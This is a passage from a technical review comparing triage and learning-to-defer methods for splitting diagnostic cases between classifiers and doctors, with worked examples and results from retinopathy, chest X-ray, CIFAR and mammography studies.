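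### Two ways to predict disagreement among doctors

Doctors don't come with a ready-made uncertainty score, so the retinopathy study estimated their uncertainty with a method that the same team had developed to find patients who need a second opinion. In *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions*, Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) tried to predict which retinal photographs doctors would disagree on. For more than 20% of the photographs, some doctors gave a grade that called for referral and others gave one that did not.

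They measured disagreement as the chance that two grades, drawn at random from those on record for a photograph, differ. If p₁ to p₅ are the shares of doctors who gave each grade, the score is

U = 1 − (p₁² + … + p₅²)

For grades of 2, 3 and 3, it is 1 − (1/9 + 4/9), or 0.44. There are two ways to predict this score for a new photograph. A developer can train a classifier to predict the shares and then apply the formula to its output. Or the developer can compute U for each training photograph and train a model to predict that directly, which Raghu and colleagues call direct uncertainty prediction. (In practice, they trained the direct models to predict only whether the score was high or low, because predicting its exact value worked poorly.)

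Estimating disagreement between doctors from a classifier's predictions gives a biased answer when the doctors have information that the model lacks. Suppose 100 patients have photographs that look alike. Half have a medical history that would lead 90% of doctors to refer them, and half have one that would lead only 10% to refer them. Within each half, two doctors disagree with probability 1 − (0.9² + 0.1²) = 0.18. The classifier can't tell the halves apart, so the best it can do is predict that 50% of doctors will refer. The estimated probability of disagreement is then 1 − (0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.5, almost three times the correct value. A model trained to predict disagreement directly has a target of 0.18 for both halves, so it predicts 0.18.

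The difference comes from the order of the steps. The classifier averages over the hidden histories before anyone measures disagreement, while the direct model averages the disagreement itself. The score U is concave, meaning that its graph curves downwards, and for such functions Jensen's inequality applies: the score of an average is at least as high as the average of the scores. If O is everything the doctors see, x is the part the model sees, and P(O) is the resulting set of grade shares, then

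U(average of P(O), given x) ≥ average of U(P(O)), given x

The two sides are equal only if the hidden information doesn't change how doctors would grade. Raghu and colleagues show that otherwise the gap is the sum of the variances of the grade shares. In the example, the share of doctors who refer is 0.9 or 0.1, so its variance is 0.4² = 0.16. The share who don't refer has the same variance, so the sum is 0.32, which is the difference between 0.5 and 0.18.

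This bias overstates doctors' uncertainty most on the cases where their private information determines the answer. In triage, the hospital would then send too few of those cases to doctors, who have the most to add there.

Raghu and colleagues also give an example in which the classifier's disagreement score contains no information. Each case is a number o, drawn with equal probability from one of two bell curves (Gaussian distributions) centred at −1 and 1, both with a variance of 1. The task is to name the curve. The doctors see o, but the model is given only its size |o|, ignoring the sign. At o = 2, the curve centred at 1 has a probability of 0.98, so doctors almost always agree, and U is about 0.04. At o = −2 they agree just as often, on the other curve. A classifier given only |o| has to assign each curve a probability of 0.5 whatever the value of |o|, so its disagreement score is always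 0.5. A model that predicts disagreement directly can be exactly right, because the doctors' disagreement depends only on |o|.

The table shows how well each approach identified cases of disagreement in the paper's experiments. The figures are AUCs in per cent, so 50 is no better than chance, and each is for the best version of that approach.

| Test | Through a classifier | Directly |
|---|---|---|
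| Points from five bell curves in three dimensions, signs hidden | 69.1 | 74.6 |
| Blurred photographs of house numbers | 75.8 | 88.0 |
| Blurred CIFAR-10 images | 79.1 | 85.3 |
| Retinal photographs: doctors disagree with one another | 76.6 | 78.1 |
| Retinal photographs: the doctors' majority differs from the adjudicated grade | 79.0 | 81.0 |
| Retinal photographs: the doctors' referral decision differs from the adjudicated one | 85.5 | 86.2 |

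Direct prediction did better in every comparison, but Jensen's inequality probably isn't the only reason. In the tests with blurred images, the model's input contained everything that determined the labels, and the advantage was still large. Training a model to predict the quantity of interest may work better than calculating it from something else.

The direct model's advantage on the retinal photographs was small. The ordinary classifier initially scored 73.4% on disagreement between doctors. Raghu and colleagues raised this to 76.6%, about two thirds of the way to the direct model's 78.1%, by training a small network on the classifier's internal image features, using only photographs with several grades, and adding temperature scaling. Access to those internal features mattered more. When they gave the direct model only the classifier's final scores, it dropped to 75.9%. A hospital that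 buys a classifier and receives only its scores would probably get worse estimates than the study did.

### When the doctors agree and are wrong

A prediction of disagreement is not yet a prediction of error. If each doctor independently misjudges a referral with probability e, two doctors disagree with probability

D = 2e(1 − e)

D is 0.18 at both e = 0.1 and e = 0.9, so it doesn't distinguish a photograph that almost every doctor gets right from one that almost every doctor gets wrong. If all the doctors make the same mistake, D is zero and they appear completely certain.

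The retinal data contain a mild form of this problem. Raghu and colleagues note that individual doctors tend to give lower grades than the adjudicated ones, and a tendency shared by all the doctors wouldn't show up as disagreement between them.

The triage study trained both predictors of error on the doctors' own grades, not on adjudicated ones. Suppose that every doctor misses the disease on some photograph and the classifier detects it. In the training data, the doctors then appear certain and the classifier appears mistaken. Both estimates are wrong in the doctors' favor, so triage learns to send similar photographs to them. The study's final test used adjudicated grades, so its reported error rates already include the effect of such mistakes, except for those that the doctors' discussion did not correct.

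The last two rows of the table suggest that the problem is limited on these photographs. The direct models learned only from disagreement, but their scores still identified photographs on which the doctors' overall verdict was wrong. They also ranked photographs by how far individual grades differed from the adjudicated one. This ranking was about as accurate as one based on five doctors' grades, while the ranking derived from the classifier was about as accurate as one based on four. Apparently, doctors grading retinal photographs don't often all make the same mistake. Disagreement would be a much poorer guide to error in a field where doctors share a mistaken rule.

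Learning to defer usually avoids this fault because it trains on whether the expert's answer matches the correct label. But this depends on where the label came from. If a hospital takes the doctors' majority vote as correct, any method trained on those labels will count a unanimous mistake as the right answer.

### How one bad estimate misdirects cases

Even if both estimates rank the cases well, they may not be comparable. In the next example, a hospital knows that its doctor is right in 83% of cases of every kind. The classifier is overconfident and gives the square of the true odds, such as 81 to 1 instead of 9 to 1.

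| Kind of case | Classifier's accuracy | Classifier's confidence | Better choice | Triage chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.99 | classifier | classifier |
| B | 0.80 | 0.94 | doctor | classifier |
| C | 0.70 | 0.84 | doctor | classifier |
| D | 0.60 | 0.69 | doctor | doctor |

If the four kinds are equally common, the best division is right on 84.75% of cases. Triage is right on 80.75%, which is worse than giving every case to the doctor. The classifier ranks the cases perfectly, so the entire loss comes from comparing its inflated confidence with an accurate estimate for the doctor. Temperature scaling with T = 2 would bring the classifier's confidence back to its true accuracy, and triage would then produce the best division.

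An estimate of the doctor's error that actually measures disagreement between doctors causes a different problem, because when the error probability is small, the probability of disagreement is nearly twice as large. Suppose the doctor has time for one more case. On case P, the classifier errs with probability 0.20 and the doctor with probability 0.10. On case Q, the figures are 0.08 and 0.02. Giving the doctor P would reduce the error probability by 0.10, compared with 0.06 for Q. But two doctors would disagree on P with probability 0.18 and on Q with probability 0.04. If triage uses these figures as the doctor's error, the doctor's advantage appears to be only 0.02 on P and 0.04 on Q, so it sends Q to the doctor instead of P.

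Raghu and colleagues' triage method is partly protected against such faults, because it uses the estimates only to rank the photographs and then searches for the best share to automate. If one estimate is too high by the same amount on every photograph, the order doesn't change and the search finds the right cut-off. The search would also correct the example in the table, where the order was correct, but it can't correct the choice between P and Q, because the order there is wrong.

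Learning to defer doesn't need a separate step to put the two estimates on one scale, because the deferral output competes with the class outputs during training. The model can still learn the wrong comparison, as happened with the CIFAR-10 model that never deferred. It can also overstate the expert's accuracy, a problem the one-vs-all loss was designed to correct.

### Few answers, new staff and tired experts

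A hospital can test a classifier on as many old photographs as it has labels for, but testing a doctor takes the doctor's time. If a doctor is right on 80% of cases of some kind and has answered 20 of them, the standard error of the measured accuracy is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 20), or about 9 percentage points. With 400 answers, it falls to 2 points. If the doctor and the classifier differ in accuracy by 5 points, 20 answers are of little use for choosing between them.

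One response is to predict the missing answers, as Mozannar and Sontag had suggested. Bary, Macq and Petit (2025), in *No Need for "Learning" to Defer?*, describe a three-stage method, published by Hemmer and colleagues in 2023, that learns to approximate an expert's decisions from a limited number of them. Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen (2025), in *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations*, object that training a separate model for each expert becomes impractical in a large team and makes no use of what the experts have in common.

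A single model covers all the experts. It receives a few of an expert's past decisions, each with the image, the correct label and the expert's label, and predicts whether this expert will be right on a new image. During training, it also makes predictions for images the expert never labelled. When its confidence is at least 95%, it is trained to make the same prediction for a heavily distorted copy of the image. The trained model then generates a label for every expert on every training image, using the correct label if it predicts the expert will be right and a random incorrect one otherwise. A learning-to-defer system trains on these artificial labels and can start deferring to a new expert after only a few of their decisions.

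Ramgolam and colleagues report that with more labels per expert, the system quickly approached the accuracy of one trained on all the experts' true answers. On CIFAR-10, they tried as few as 20 labels per expert, or two per class. But their ten simulated experts were unusually easy to learn. Each was always right on eight of the ten classes and always wrong on the other two, so one answer per class would be enough to show which classes the expert got right. An expert who is right on 80% of every class would get both examples in a class right 64% of the time, and would then look perfect on that class.

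When one doctor replaces another, triage requires a new estimate of the doctor's errors but no change to the classifier. A jointly trained classifier may have specialised in the cases the previous doctor was bad at, so it may need retraining as well.

Dang, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, developed a method for systems that have to learn while they work. The available experts can change from case to case, and so can their reliability. After each decision, the system gets feedback only on whether the chosen decision maker was right. It has to pick a decision maker at random now and then, including some that currently look worse, because otherwise it could not detect that they had improved. A hospital might not accept random choices for serious cases.

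Dang and colleagues prove that, under assumptions including that a linear model computes the scores, total regret grows no faster than T^(2/3), where T is now the number of cases. The average loss per case from having to learn therefore shrinks at least as fast as 1/T^(1/3). Halving this bound on the average loss takes eight times as many cases. Under a more favourable condition, it eventually takes about four times as many.

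Even a single doctor's reliability varies during the day. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. The share of healthy patients they correctly cleared fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. Standard learning to defer uses the expert's average reliability over the whole day, so it defers too much when the expert is tired and too little when the expert is fresh. Triage with a fixed estimate of the doctor's error has the same problem.

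Mou and colleagues gave the deferral rule a network that tracks the order of the cases and whether the expert was right on earlier deferrals. They tested it on CIFAR-10 with simulated experts whose accuracy rose and fell like that of three real online workers. System accuracy rose from 90.4% to 93.7% for the worker with the sharpest decline, and from 93.9% to 94.8% for the one with the smallest gain. The gains were similar when they replayed the workers' real answers, though the smallest could have been due to chance. In a simulation with chest X-rays, the average AUC rose from 0.79 to 0.84. They exaggerated the radiologist's fatigue to make differences between methods visible, so this result doesn't estimate what a hospital would gain.

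Most of the improvement came from knowing the usual pattern of the expert's performance. When Mou and colleagues withheld all feedback about the expert's recent answers in the CIFAR-10 test, accuracy fell by at most 0.36 percentage points. Feedback mattered more when the expert departed from the usual pattern. But a system that has stopped deferring to a tired expert receives no feedback showing that the expert has recovered.

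These results could help triage as much as they could help learning to defer. Mou and colleagues show that, in the ideal case, only the deferral rule has to change when the expert tires, because the most likely class for an image is the same at any hour. A hospital using triage could add the time of day to its model of the doctor's errors without changing the classifier. This would probably provide much of the benefit if its doctors tire in a regular way.

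### Deferring without training a deferral rule

Bary and colleagues think that a system whose staff keep changing shouldn't have to train a deferral rule at all. They point out that published learning-to-defer systems needed between 700 and 179,200 labelled examples, and that standard systems need retraining when an expert leaves or improves. Their alternative takes an existing classifier and uses conformal prediction, which replaces the classifier's single answer with a set of plausible ones. It works as follows:

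1. Take some labelled cases that the classifier hasn't trained on. For each one, measure how poorly the correct label fits the classifier's output, for example as 1 minus the probability it received.
2. Choose a tolerated miss rate α, such as 5%, and find the cut-off that 95% of these measurements stay below.
3. For a new case, keep every label that stays below the cut-off.
4. If only one label remains, accept it. If several remain, ask the person who has been best at telling those particular labels apart.

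Suppose the cut-off keeps every label with a probability of at least 0.12. An image with probabilities of 0.55 for "cat" and 0.40 for "dog" gets the set {cat, dog}. One person is right on 95% of all images but on only 70% of cats and dogs. Another is right on 88% overall and on 96% of cats and dogs, so the image goes to the second person. Bary and colleagues measure this skill by taking a person's past cases in which both the correct label and the person's answer were in the set, and counting how many they got right.

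A prediction set avoids some of the difficulties with confidence. It contains the correct label in about 95% of cases even if the classifier is overconfident, because the cut-off is based on real outcomes. But the 95% is an average over all cases, so it can hide a much lower rate on a difficult group. It also holds only if new cases resemble the ones used to set the cut-off, so a faulty camera undermines it as easily as it undermines temperature scaling.

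The best accuracy on CIFAR-10H was 99.57%, compared with 92.39% for the classifier alone. The most accurate available person for each image, chosen with hindsight, would have been right on 98.95%. To reach the best result, people had to decide about 5,600 of the 9,000 images. Bary and colleagues report up to 11 times less work per person than when always asking the most accurate person, but this is mainly because the method spreads the questions over more people.

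On ImageNet-16H, the largest gain over the classifier was about 1 percentage point, with people deciding only about 11 of 200 images. The people had labelled distorted images while the classifiers were given undistorted ones, so this test may understate what people could contribute. In both tests, Bary and colleagues reported accuracy at the value of α that made it highest, but a clinic would have to choose α in advance.

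The method also needs enough past answers from each person to estimate how often they make each kind of mistake. In the main CIFAR-10H test, it had about 20 per class from each person. In one set-up, when it had only about 15, its accuracy fell below that of the best person chosen with hindsight. The method also doesn't adjust for the difficulty of individual images. It assumes that a person who confuses cats and dogs does so equally often on every picture of them. Learning to defer can pick up differences in difficulty between images if it has enough data.

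More importantly for triage, the rule never compares the person with the classifier. If the set is {cat, dog}, the image goes to a person even when the classifier would be right 80% of the time and the best available person would be right only 75% of the time. Choosing α to maximise accuracy corrects for this on average, but not case by case. In this respect the method resembles Chow's rule, with a better way of choosing whom to ask. Bary and colleagues compared it with the classifier alone, with individual people and with simpler ways of picking a person, but not with a trained deferral system. Their results therefore don't show how much accuracy a hospital would lose by not retraining.

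## Whether joint training beats two separate estimates

A hospital that already has a classifier can estimate the classifier's errors and the doctor's errors without retraining anything. Learning to defer takes more work, so it is worth using only if it is more accurate. Mozannar and Sontag made the most direct comparison of the two approaches, using triage with both estimates as the baseline.

### Direct comparisons on images, tweets and X-rays

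The table shows system accuracy in six of their tests, with differences in percentage points. Where it gives only a difference, the figure is an average over many simulated datasets or several values of k.

| Test | How the expert answers | Triage | Joint training | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated points, straight-line models | uses the best possible rule for one of two groups | – | – | 6.39 |
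| CIFAR-10, full training set | always right on the first k of 10 classes, guesses on the rest | – | – | 1.01 |
| CIFAR-10, 2,000 training images | the same, with k = 5 | 62.33% | 70.12% | 7.79 |
| CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes | right 94% of the time on the first k classes, guesses on the rest | – | – | 1.60 |
| CIFAR-10H | gives a label drawn at random from about 50 people's labels | 95.09% | 96.29% | 1.20 |
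| Offensive tweets | knows the answer for 75% of tweets in African-American English and 90% of others, guesses on the rest | 92.42% | 92.91% | 0.49 |

Every expert here is simulated, and only the one for CIFAR-10H is based on real people's answers. The CIFAR-100 figure covers k from 30 to 90. Outside that range, the two methods did about equally well.

The average gain of 6.39 points (95% confidence interval 3.71 to 9.06) comes from the simulation with two groups and linear classifiers, for which Mozannar and Sontag generated 200 datasets with 1,000 training points each. Joint training beat triage only when α, the weight on cases the expert gets right, was 0. It then did as well as a system given each point's group in advance. The gain therefore required both a model too simple for the whole task and a training objective that gave no weight to cases the expert already gets right.

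Specialisation can't explain the large gain with 2,000 CIFAR-10 images in the same way, because that test used α = 1, which gives the classifier no extra reason to concentrate on the expert's mistakes. Mozannar and Sontag attribute the gain to joint training needing only one network where triage needs two, which matters when data are scarce. But they also tried joint training with a separate network for the deferral output and report identical results. That counts against their explanation, unless sharing a network helps only with very little data. If sharing does matter, triage could also benefit from it. The error predictors of Raghu and colleagues reuse numbers the classifier has already computed, so they probably need fewer examples than a second network trained from scratch.

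In their main CIFAR-10 test, Mozannar and Sontag deliberately weakened the classifier by using a smaller network and leaving out data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images. The classifier was right on 90.47% of the test images, compared with 96.2% for a fully tuned version. Even with this weaker classifier, joint training added only about one percentage point.

On CIFAR-10H, joint training also used much more of the expert's time. It deferred about 48% of the images, while triage deferred about 21%. Triage was no more accurate than the simulated person alone, who was right on 95.22% of the images. Compared with triage, joint training used 28 more expert answers per 100 images to avoid 1.2 errors, or about 23 answers per error avoided. A clinic short of doctors might reasonably prefer triage. The test doesn't show which method would be more accurate with the same number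 of deferrals.

A test on a public collection of more than 224,000 chest X-rays did hold the number of deferrals equal. The system looked for five conditions, and the simulated radiologist's accuracy could differ between patients with and without a support device, such as a tube. When the radiologist was right 70% of the time on every patient, joint training raised the system's highest AUC by only 0.003 to 0.010, depending on the condition. When the radiologist was always right on patients with devices and right 70% of the time on the others, the gain was 0.019 to 0.042. Mozannar and Sontag had calibrated the baselines with temperature scaling, so overconfidence in the baselines is unlikely to explain all of the gain.

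The same test included a simpler form of triage that used only the classifier's confidence. Averaged over all levels of deferral, joint training beat it by roughly twice as much as it beat triage with both estimates. In other words, adding an estimate of the radiologist's errors achieved about half of the improvement without any change to the classifier. (When the radiologist was equally accurate on everyone, the two forms of triage tied, as the theory predicts.)

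Joint training kept its advantage here as the training set grew, because it continued to improve while triage levelled off. So we can't conclude from the CIFAR-10 result with 2,000 images that joint training helps mainly when data are scarce.

### Experts drawn from real people's votes

Okati and colleagues used the same collection of tweets, but with the labels that people had actually given. Three to five people had labelled each of the 24,783 tweets as hate speech, offensive or neither. In a second test, on 10,000 galaxy pictures, at least 30 people had labelled each picture. Okati and colleagues counted the most common label as correct, and when a method deferred a case, they drew one of its recorded labels at random as the human's answer.

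The paper's "full automation triage" baseline is the most informative comparison, because it doesn't retrain the classifier. The paper's alternating procedure reached the lowest error of any method, when people could decide at most 80% of the tweets and at most 60% of the galaxies. The results are plotted as curves, so it is hard to say how large the advantage was.

A randomly drawn vote also differs from one doctor's judgment because the person voting changes from case to case, so a classifier can't adapt to anyone's particular weaknesses. It can only learn which cases people tend to disagree about, and many of those are probably difficult for the classifier too. It therefore has less room to specialise than it would in a hospital with one or two regular readers.

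Verma and Nalisnick followed this set-up closely on the tweets and galaxies, and added a test on skin lesions with a simulated expert who was right 74% of the time. Their one-vs-all loss had the lowest error on the tweets and galaxies, ahead of the method of Okati and colleagues, and was competitive with the best methods on the skin lesions. Each team therefore found its own method best on the same two collections, so choices about training and tuning may matter as much as the differences between the methods. Verma and Nalisnick didn't include full automation triage, so their results don't isolate the effect of joint training. The experiments by Wilder and colleagues did, using recorded answers from pathologists and galaxy volunteers, and the gains from joint training mostly shrank as the networks grew.

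### Uncertainty as an input to the deferral rule

Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2021), in *Incorporating Uncertainty in Learning to Defer Algorithms for Safe Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, compared three methods on medical data:

1. Direct triage uses an ensemble of 50 networks, each of which votes on the diagnosis. It defers a patient when the entropy of the votes is above a threshold.
2. Learning to defer trains a single diagnostic network with an extra output for deferral.
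3. Learning to defer with uncertainty trains the same kind of ensemble as direct triage. It then feeds the 50 probabilities and two measures of entropy into a small second network, which gives a diagnosis or defers.

The table shows how many patients the second and third methods had to defer to reach the same F1 score on the patients they kept. F1 normally combines the share of sick patients that a system finds with the share of its positive diagnoses that are right, and a perfect score is 1.

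| Diagnosis | F1 score | Deferred by learning to defer | Deferred when uncertainty is an input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack, from discharge notes | 0.88 | 55% | 38% |
| Any additional illness, from hospital records | 0.82 | 54% | 49% |
| Fluid around the lungs, from X-rays | 0.96 | 69% | 36% |
| Collapsed lung, from X-rays | 0.84 | 75% | 51% |

Direct triage nearly matched the third method on heart attacks. To reach an F1 score of about 0.90, direct triage deferred 51% of patients and the third method deferred 49%. Direct triage did badly on the other tasks. All 50 networks agreed on 86% of the patients in the hospital records, so direct triage could defer at most 14%, which raised the F1 score only from 0.70 to 0.73. On the X-rays, the networks agreed on every patient, so direct triage could not defer anyone.

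Much of this failure comes from counting votes. Fifty networks that each give a diagnosis a probability of 0.51 produce the same unanimous vote as fifty networks at 0.99. Liu and colleagues also tried a measure that uses the probabilities, but it didn't improve the results. The formula they give sums −P log P over the networks, where P is the probability of illness. It leaves out the probability of health, so it treats a patient at 0.2 as more uncertain than one at 0.6. A better measure of uncertainty might have made direct triage more competitive.

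The F1 scores may also be misleading. For collapsed lungs, learning to defer found only 42% of the sick patients among the cases it kept, while the version with uncertainty found 85%. At 42%, an ordinary F1 score can't exceed 0.59, so the reported 0.84 must measure something else, perhaps how well the method identifies patients without the disease. In this case, comparing the methods at equal scores understates the advantage of adding uncertainty.

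No doctors took part in any of these tests. Liu and colleagues gave every deferral the same penalty, and their score for the whole patient group assumes that every deferred patient gets the right diagnosis. None of the three methods estimates the doctor's error, so direct triage here is closer to Chow's rule than to triage with two estimates.

The study is still useful evidence for training in stages. Its most successful method finishes training the diagnostic networks before it learns when to defer, and Liu and colleagues describe it as a "wrapper" that could fit around any existing diagnostic model. It beat a network that learned to diagnose and defer at the same time. The wrapper had an advantage because it used 50 networks rather than one, but the comparison shows that a learned deferral rule can add a lot to a classifier that is no longer being trained.

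### A bound on what staged training can lose

Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues (2022), in *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans*, worked out how much accuracy a system can lose when its developers finish the classifier before training the deferral rule. They compared this staged training with the best combination of classifier and deferral rule that the same types of model allow. They assumed unlimited data and optimal training for both approaches, so any difference comes from the limits of the models.

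The result uses the VC dimension, a measure of a model's flexibility. It is the largest number of points, in some arrangement, that the model can label in every possible way. A straight line that divides a plane has a VC dimension of 3, because some line can produce each combination of yes and no labels for three points in a triangle, but at least one combination is impossible for any four points.

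Suppose a clinic sees four kinds of patient, and plotting two measurements puts the four kinds at the corners of a square. Patients at opposite corners need the same answer, and patients at neighbouring corners need different ones. A straight line can classify any three kinds correctly, but not all four.

| Kind | Share of patients | Doctor | Classifier after ordinary training | Classifier after joint training |
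|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24% | wrong | wrong | right |
| B | 26% | right | right | wrong |
| C | 25% | right | right | right |
| D | 25% | right | right | right |

Ordinary training produces a classifier that gets A wrong, because A is the rarest kind. The doctor also misreads A, so no deferral rule can help, and the system errs on 24% of patients. Joint training produces a classifier that gets B wrong instead, but the system sends those patients to the doctor and makes no errors.

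The theorem generalises this example. If the classifier's VC dimension is d, there is some mix of patients and some expert for which staged training loses at least 1/(d + 1) in accuracy. For a straight line in a plane, this minimum is one quarter, and the loss in the example is close to that. The theorem also gives an upper limit on the loss, equal to the deferral rule's VC dimension divided by the classifier's. This limit holds for the most favourable types of model with those dimensions, but not for all.

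With a classifier of dimension 1,000,000 and a deferral rule of dimension 10,000, the worst-case loss for the best choice of models lies between 0.0001 and 1 percentage point. If the deferral rule is as flexible as the classifier, the upper limit is 100%, which is uninformative. The theorem covers yes-or-no tasks. It describes the worst possible patients and expert, so a typical hospital could lose much less.

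Charusaie and colleagues also tested the prediction on CIFAR-10, with a simulated expert who was always right on five classes and guessed on the others. The advantage of joint training shrank as they enlarged the classifier from a small network while keeping the size of the deferral rule fixed. This agrees with the bound and with Wilder and colleagues' results, although one dataset can't show how quickly the advantage disappears on others.

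### When few cases have the expert's answer

Suppose a hospital has 50,000 X-rays with confirmed diagnoses, but its new radiologist has read only 2,000 of them. Staged training can use all 50,000 for the classifier and then the 2,000 for the deferral rule, while joint training in its simplest form can use only the 2,000.

Charusaie and colleagues proved error bounds that reflect this. The bound for staged training depends on how well the large set determines the classifier, while the bound for joint training depends on the small set. Their result assumes that the model can represent the best possible classifier, in which case joint training gains no benefit from specialisation to offset having less data.

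In their CIFAR-10 test, staged training did better than joint training when most of the images lacked the expert's answer. They also tried a version of joint training that first learns to predict the correct class from all the images, then uses the images with expert answers to learn when to defer. It did better than simple joint training but still did worse than staged training when expert answers were scarce.

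Mozannar and Sontag got the opposite result on CIFAR-10H with a similar method. They had 50,000 images without the expert's answer and 5,000 with it. Training first on the large set and then learning to defer gave 96.03% accuracy, compared with 95.09% for triage. Their best result, 96.29%, came from predicting the expert's missing answers. The expert made only about 240 mistakes on the 5,000 images, so the data contained little evidence of where the expert was weak, whichever method was used. The two studies used different networks and very different experts, and it isn't clear which difference reversed the result. A shortage of expert answers favours staged training, but filling in the missing answers well can apparently make up for the shortage.

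A hospital can also choose which cases to show the expert. Charusaie and colleagues propose keeping a set of models that all fit the expert's known mistakes, and asking the expert only about cases on which these models disagree. Once the remaining models agree well enough, the hospital uses one of them to predict the expert's mistakes on all the other cases, and trains the classifier and deferral rule on those predictions. Each halving of the tolerated error requires roughly the same number of additional expert answers, whereas with randomly chosen cases it requires roughly four times as many answers in total. The proof assumes that some available model predicts the expert's mistakes perfectly, which is unlikely for a real doctor. But the questioning stage could help either method, because triage also needs an estimate of the expert's errors.

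*Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) presents a training method for settings with several experts. It asks at most one expert about each training case, rather than all of them, and asks most often where the candidate deferral rules still disagree. It matched the accuracy of standard training with less than 40% of the usual number of expert answers. The method has one version for joint training and another for a fixed classifier, so the cost of consulting many experts doesn't by itself decide between the two approaches.

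### How a charge for deferring can cause underfitting

Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2022) found in *Post-hoc Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* that existing joint losses can make a classifier underfit when developers add a high penalty for the expert's time to the training loss.

The Mozannar–Sontag loss weights each action by the highest cost of any action on that case minus the action's own cost. Suppose deferring carries an extra charge c, and the expert is wrong on a training case. Deferring then has the highest cost, 1 + c, so its weight is zero. The correct class has zero cost and weight 1 + c. Each wrong class has a cost of 1, so its weight is c, whereas it would be zero without the charge. Training therefore slightly rewards the model for predicting any wrong class on that case.

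With K classes, the correct class gets this share of the total weight:

(1 + c) / (1 + Kc)

If c is 0.5, the share is 75% with two classes, 25% with ten and about 3% with a hundred. The correct class still has the largest weight, so a flexible model with unlimited data would learn the right answer. With limited data, the difference between the correct class and the others becomes hard to learn. This problem also affects cases that the expert gets wrong, where an accurate classifier matters most.

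In their X-ray test, Mozannar and Sontag limited the radiologist's workload in a different way. They ranked the patients by the difference between the deferral output and the highest class output, then deferred as many as the limit allowed. A hospital that wants to train jointly could do the same, with no charge for deferring in the loss. (This ranking doesn't solve the other causes of underfitting, such as the added terms for several experts.)

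Narasimhan and colleagues recommend training the classifier in the ordinary way, then leaving it unchanged while training a separate function to predict whether its error probability exceeds the cost of using the expert. They report better results with this post-hoc method on standard tests of learning to defer, and on tests in which a small model can pass a case to a larger one. As in triage, the classifier doesn't adapt to the expert, but the method learns the decision to defer directly instead of comparing two estimates. Evidence for the method therefore counts against retraining the classifier, but doesn't necessarily support using two separate estimates.

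Keeping the classifier unchanged also has practical advantages. If a hospital has already tested and approved a diagnostic model, it can add or replace a deferral rule without rechecking every diagnosis. It still has to test the new division of cases, since a bad rule can send patients to the wrong decision maker. With large pretrained models, retraining for each new team of doctors could also take far more computation than fitting a small deferral function.

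### Conditions that favour each method

Joint training helps most when the classifier is too simple for the whole task, the expert is much better on one recognisable part of it, and the expert has enough time to handle that part. The gain of 6.39 points came under these conditions. The X-ray results are consistent with this, since joint training had a larger advantage when the radiologist's accuracy varied more between patients. If the expert is about equally good on everything, joint training has less to adapt to, and even triage by the classifier's confidence alone may be good enough.

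Joint training looks better when a hospital has few cases but the expert has answered all of them, as in the test with 2,000 images, though the reason for that result is uncertain. When there are many diagnosed cases but only a few expert answers, it is safer to train the classifier on all the cases and estimate the expert's errors separately.

Separate training is probably the better choice for large models. The direct accuracy comparisons date from 2020 to 2022 and used networks that are small by current standards, but the bound and the experiments with growing networks both suggest that larger classifiers gain less from joint training. Retraining a larger classifier also takes more compute.

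A hospital can check whether specialisation is likely to help before it builds a joint system. It can train a second copy of its classifier only on the kinds of case where the doctor is weak, then compare the two copies on new cases of those kinds. In the two-group example, accuracy on group B would rise from 50% to 95%, a strong reason to train jointly. If accuracy hardly changes, the ordinary classifier loses little accuracy on those cases by also learning the others. The second copy may even do worse, because it has fewer training examples.

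The retinopathy classifier looks like a poor candidate for joint training. A single doctor was less likely than the classifier to err on only about 5% of the photographs. If the hospital deferred just those, a classifier specialised in the rest would train on nearly the same photographs as an ordinary one. Joint training could still help if a very different division of the photographs worked better, but the hospital would probably gain more from better estimates of when the classifier or the doctor will err.

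## What happens in clinics and other workplaces

Most comparisons of triage with joint training used simulated experts. Studies of breast cancer and tuberculosis screening have used the recorded decisions of real doctors, and one followed a classifier in daily use. The systems in these studies are simpler than triage with two estimates because they route each case by the classifier's score alone and don't estimate how uncertain a particular reader is about a particular image.

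### Learning at which scores to trust the doctor

A hospital often can't retrain a classifier it has bought, because the manufacturer may not share the training data or regulators may have approved the product only in a fixed form. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022; final version in *Nature Medicine*, 2023) therefore presents CoDoC, a deferral rule that leaves the classifier unchanged. For each past case, CoDoC needs the classifier's score, the doctor's opinion, and whether the patient turned out to have the disease, but not the image.

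Screening programmes judge readers by sensitivity, the share of patients with the disease whom the reader flags, and specificity, the share of patients without it whom the reader clears. CoDoC weights one measure by λ and the other by 1 − λ. It then defers to the doctors at every score where their past answers would raise the weighted sum.

Suppose a classifier clears every woman with a score below 0.5. Scores near 0.4 occur in 4% of women with cancer and 5% of women without it. At those scores, doctors flagged 60% of the women with cancer and 10% of the others. Deferring these cases to doctors raises sensitivity by 0.04 × 0.6, or 2.4 percentage points, and lowers specificity by 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.5 points. If sensitivity and specificity are weighted equally, CoDoC defers these cases because the gain is larger than the loss.

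If 16 women in 1,000 have cancer, deferring these cases finds 0.4 more cancers per 1,000 women but falsely flags 4.9 more healthy women. Triage by error probability counts every error equally, so it would leave these cases with the classifier. A screening programme that wants to use triage therefore has to decide first how much worse it is to miss a cancer than to raise a false alarm.

*Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) describes decision referral, an earlier method for mammograms that also relies on the score. The classifier decides the mammograms on which its certainty is very high and refers the rest to a radiologist. Dvijotham and colleagues describe the method as a threshold search, in which developers try cut-offs on past cases and keep the ones that give the best combined performance.

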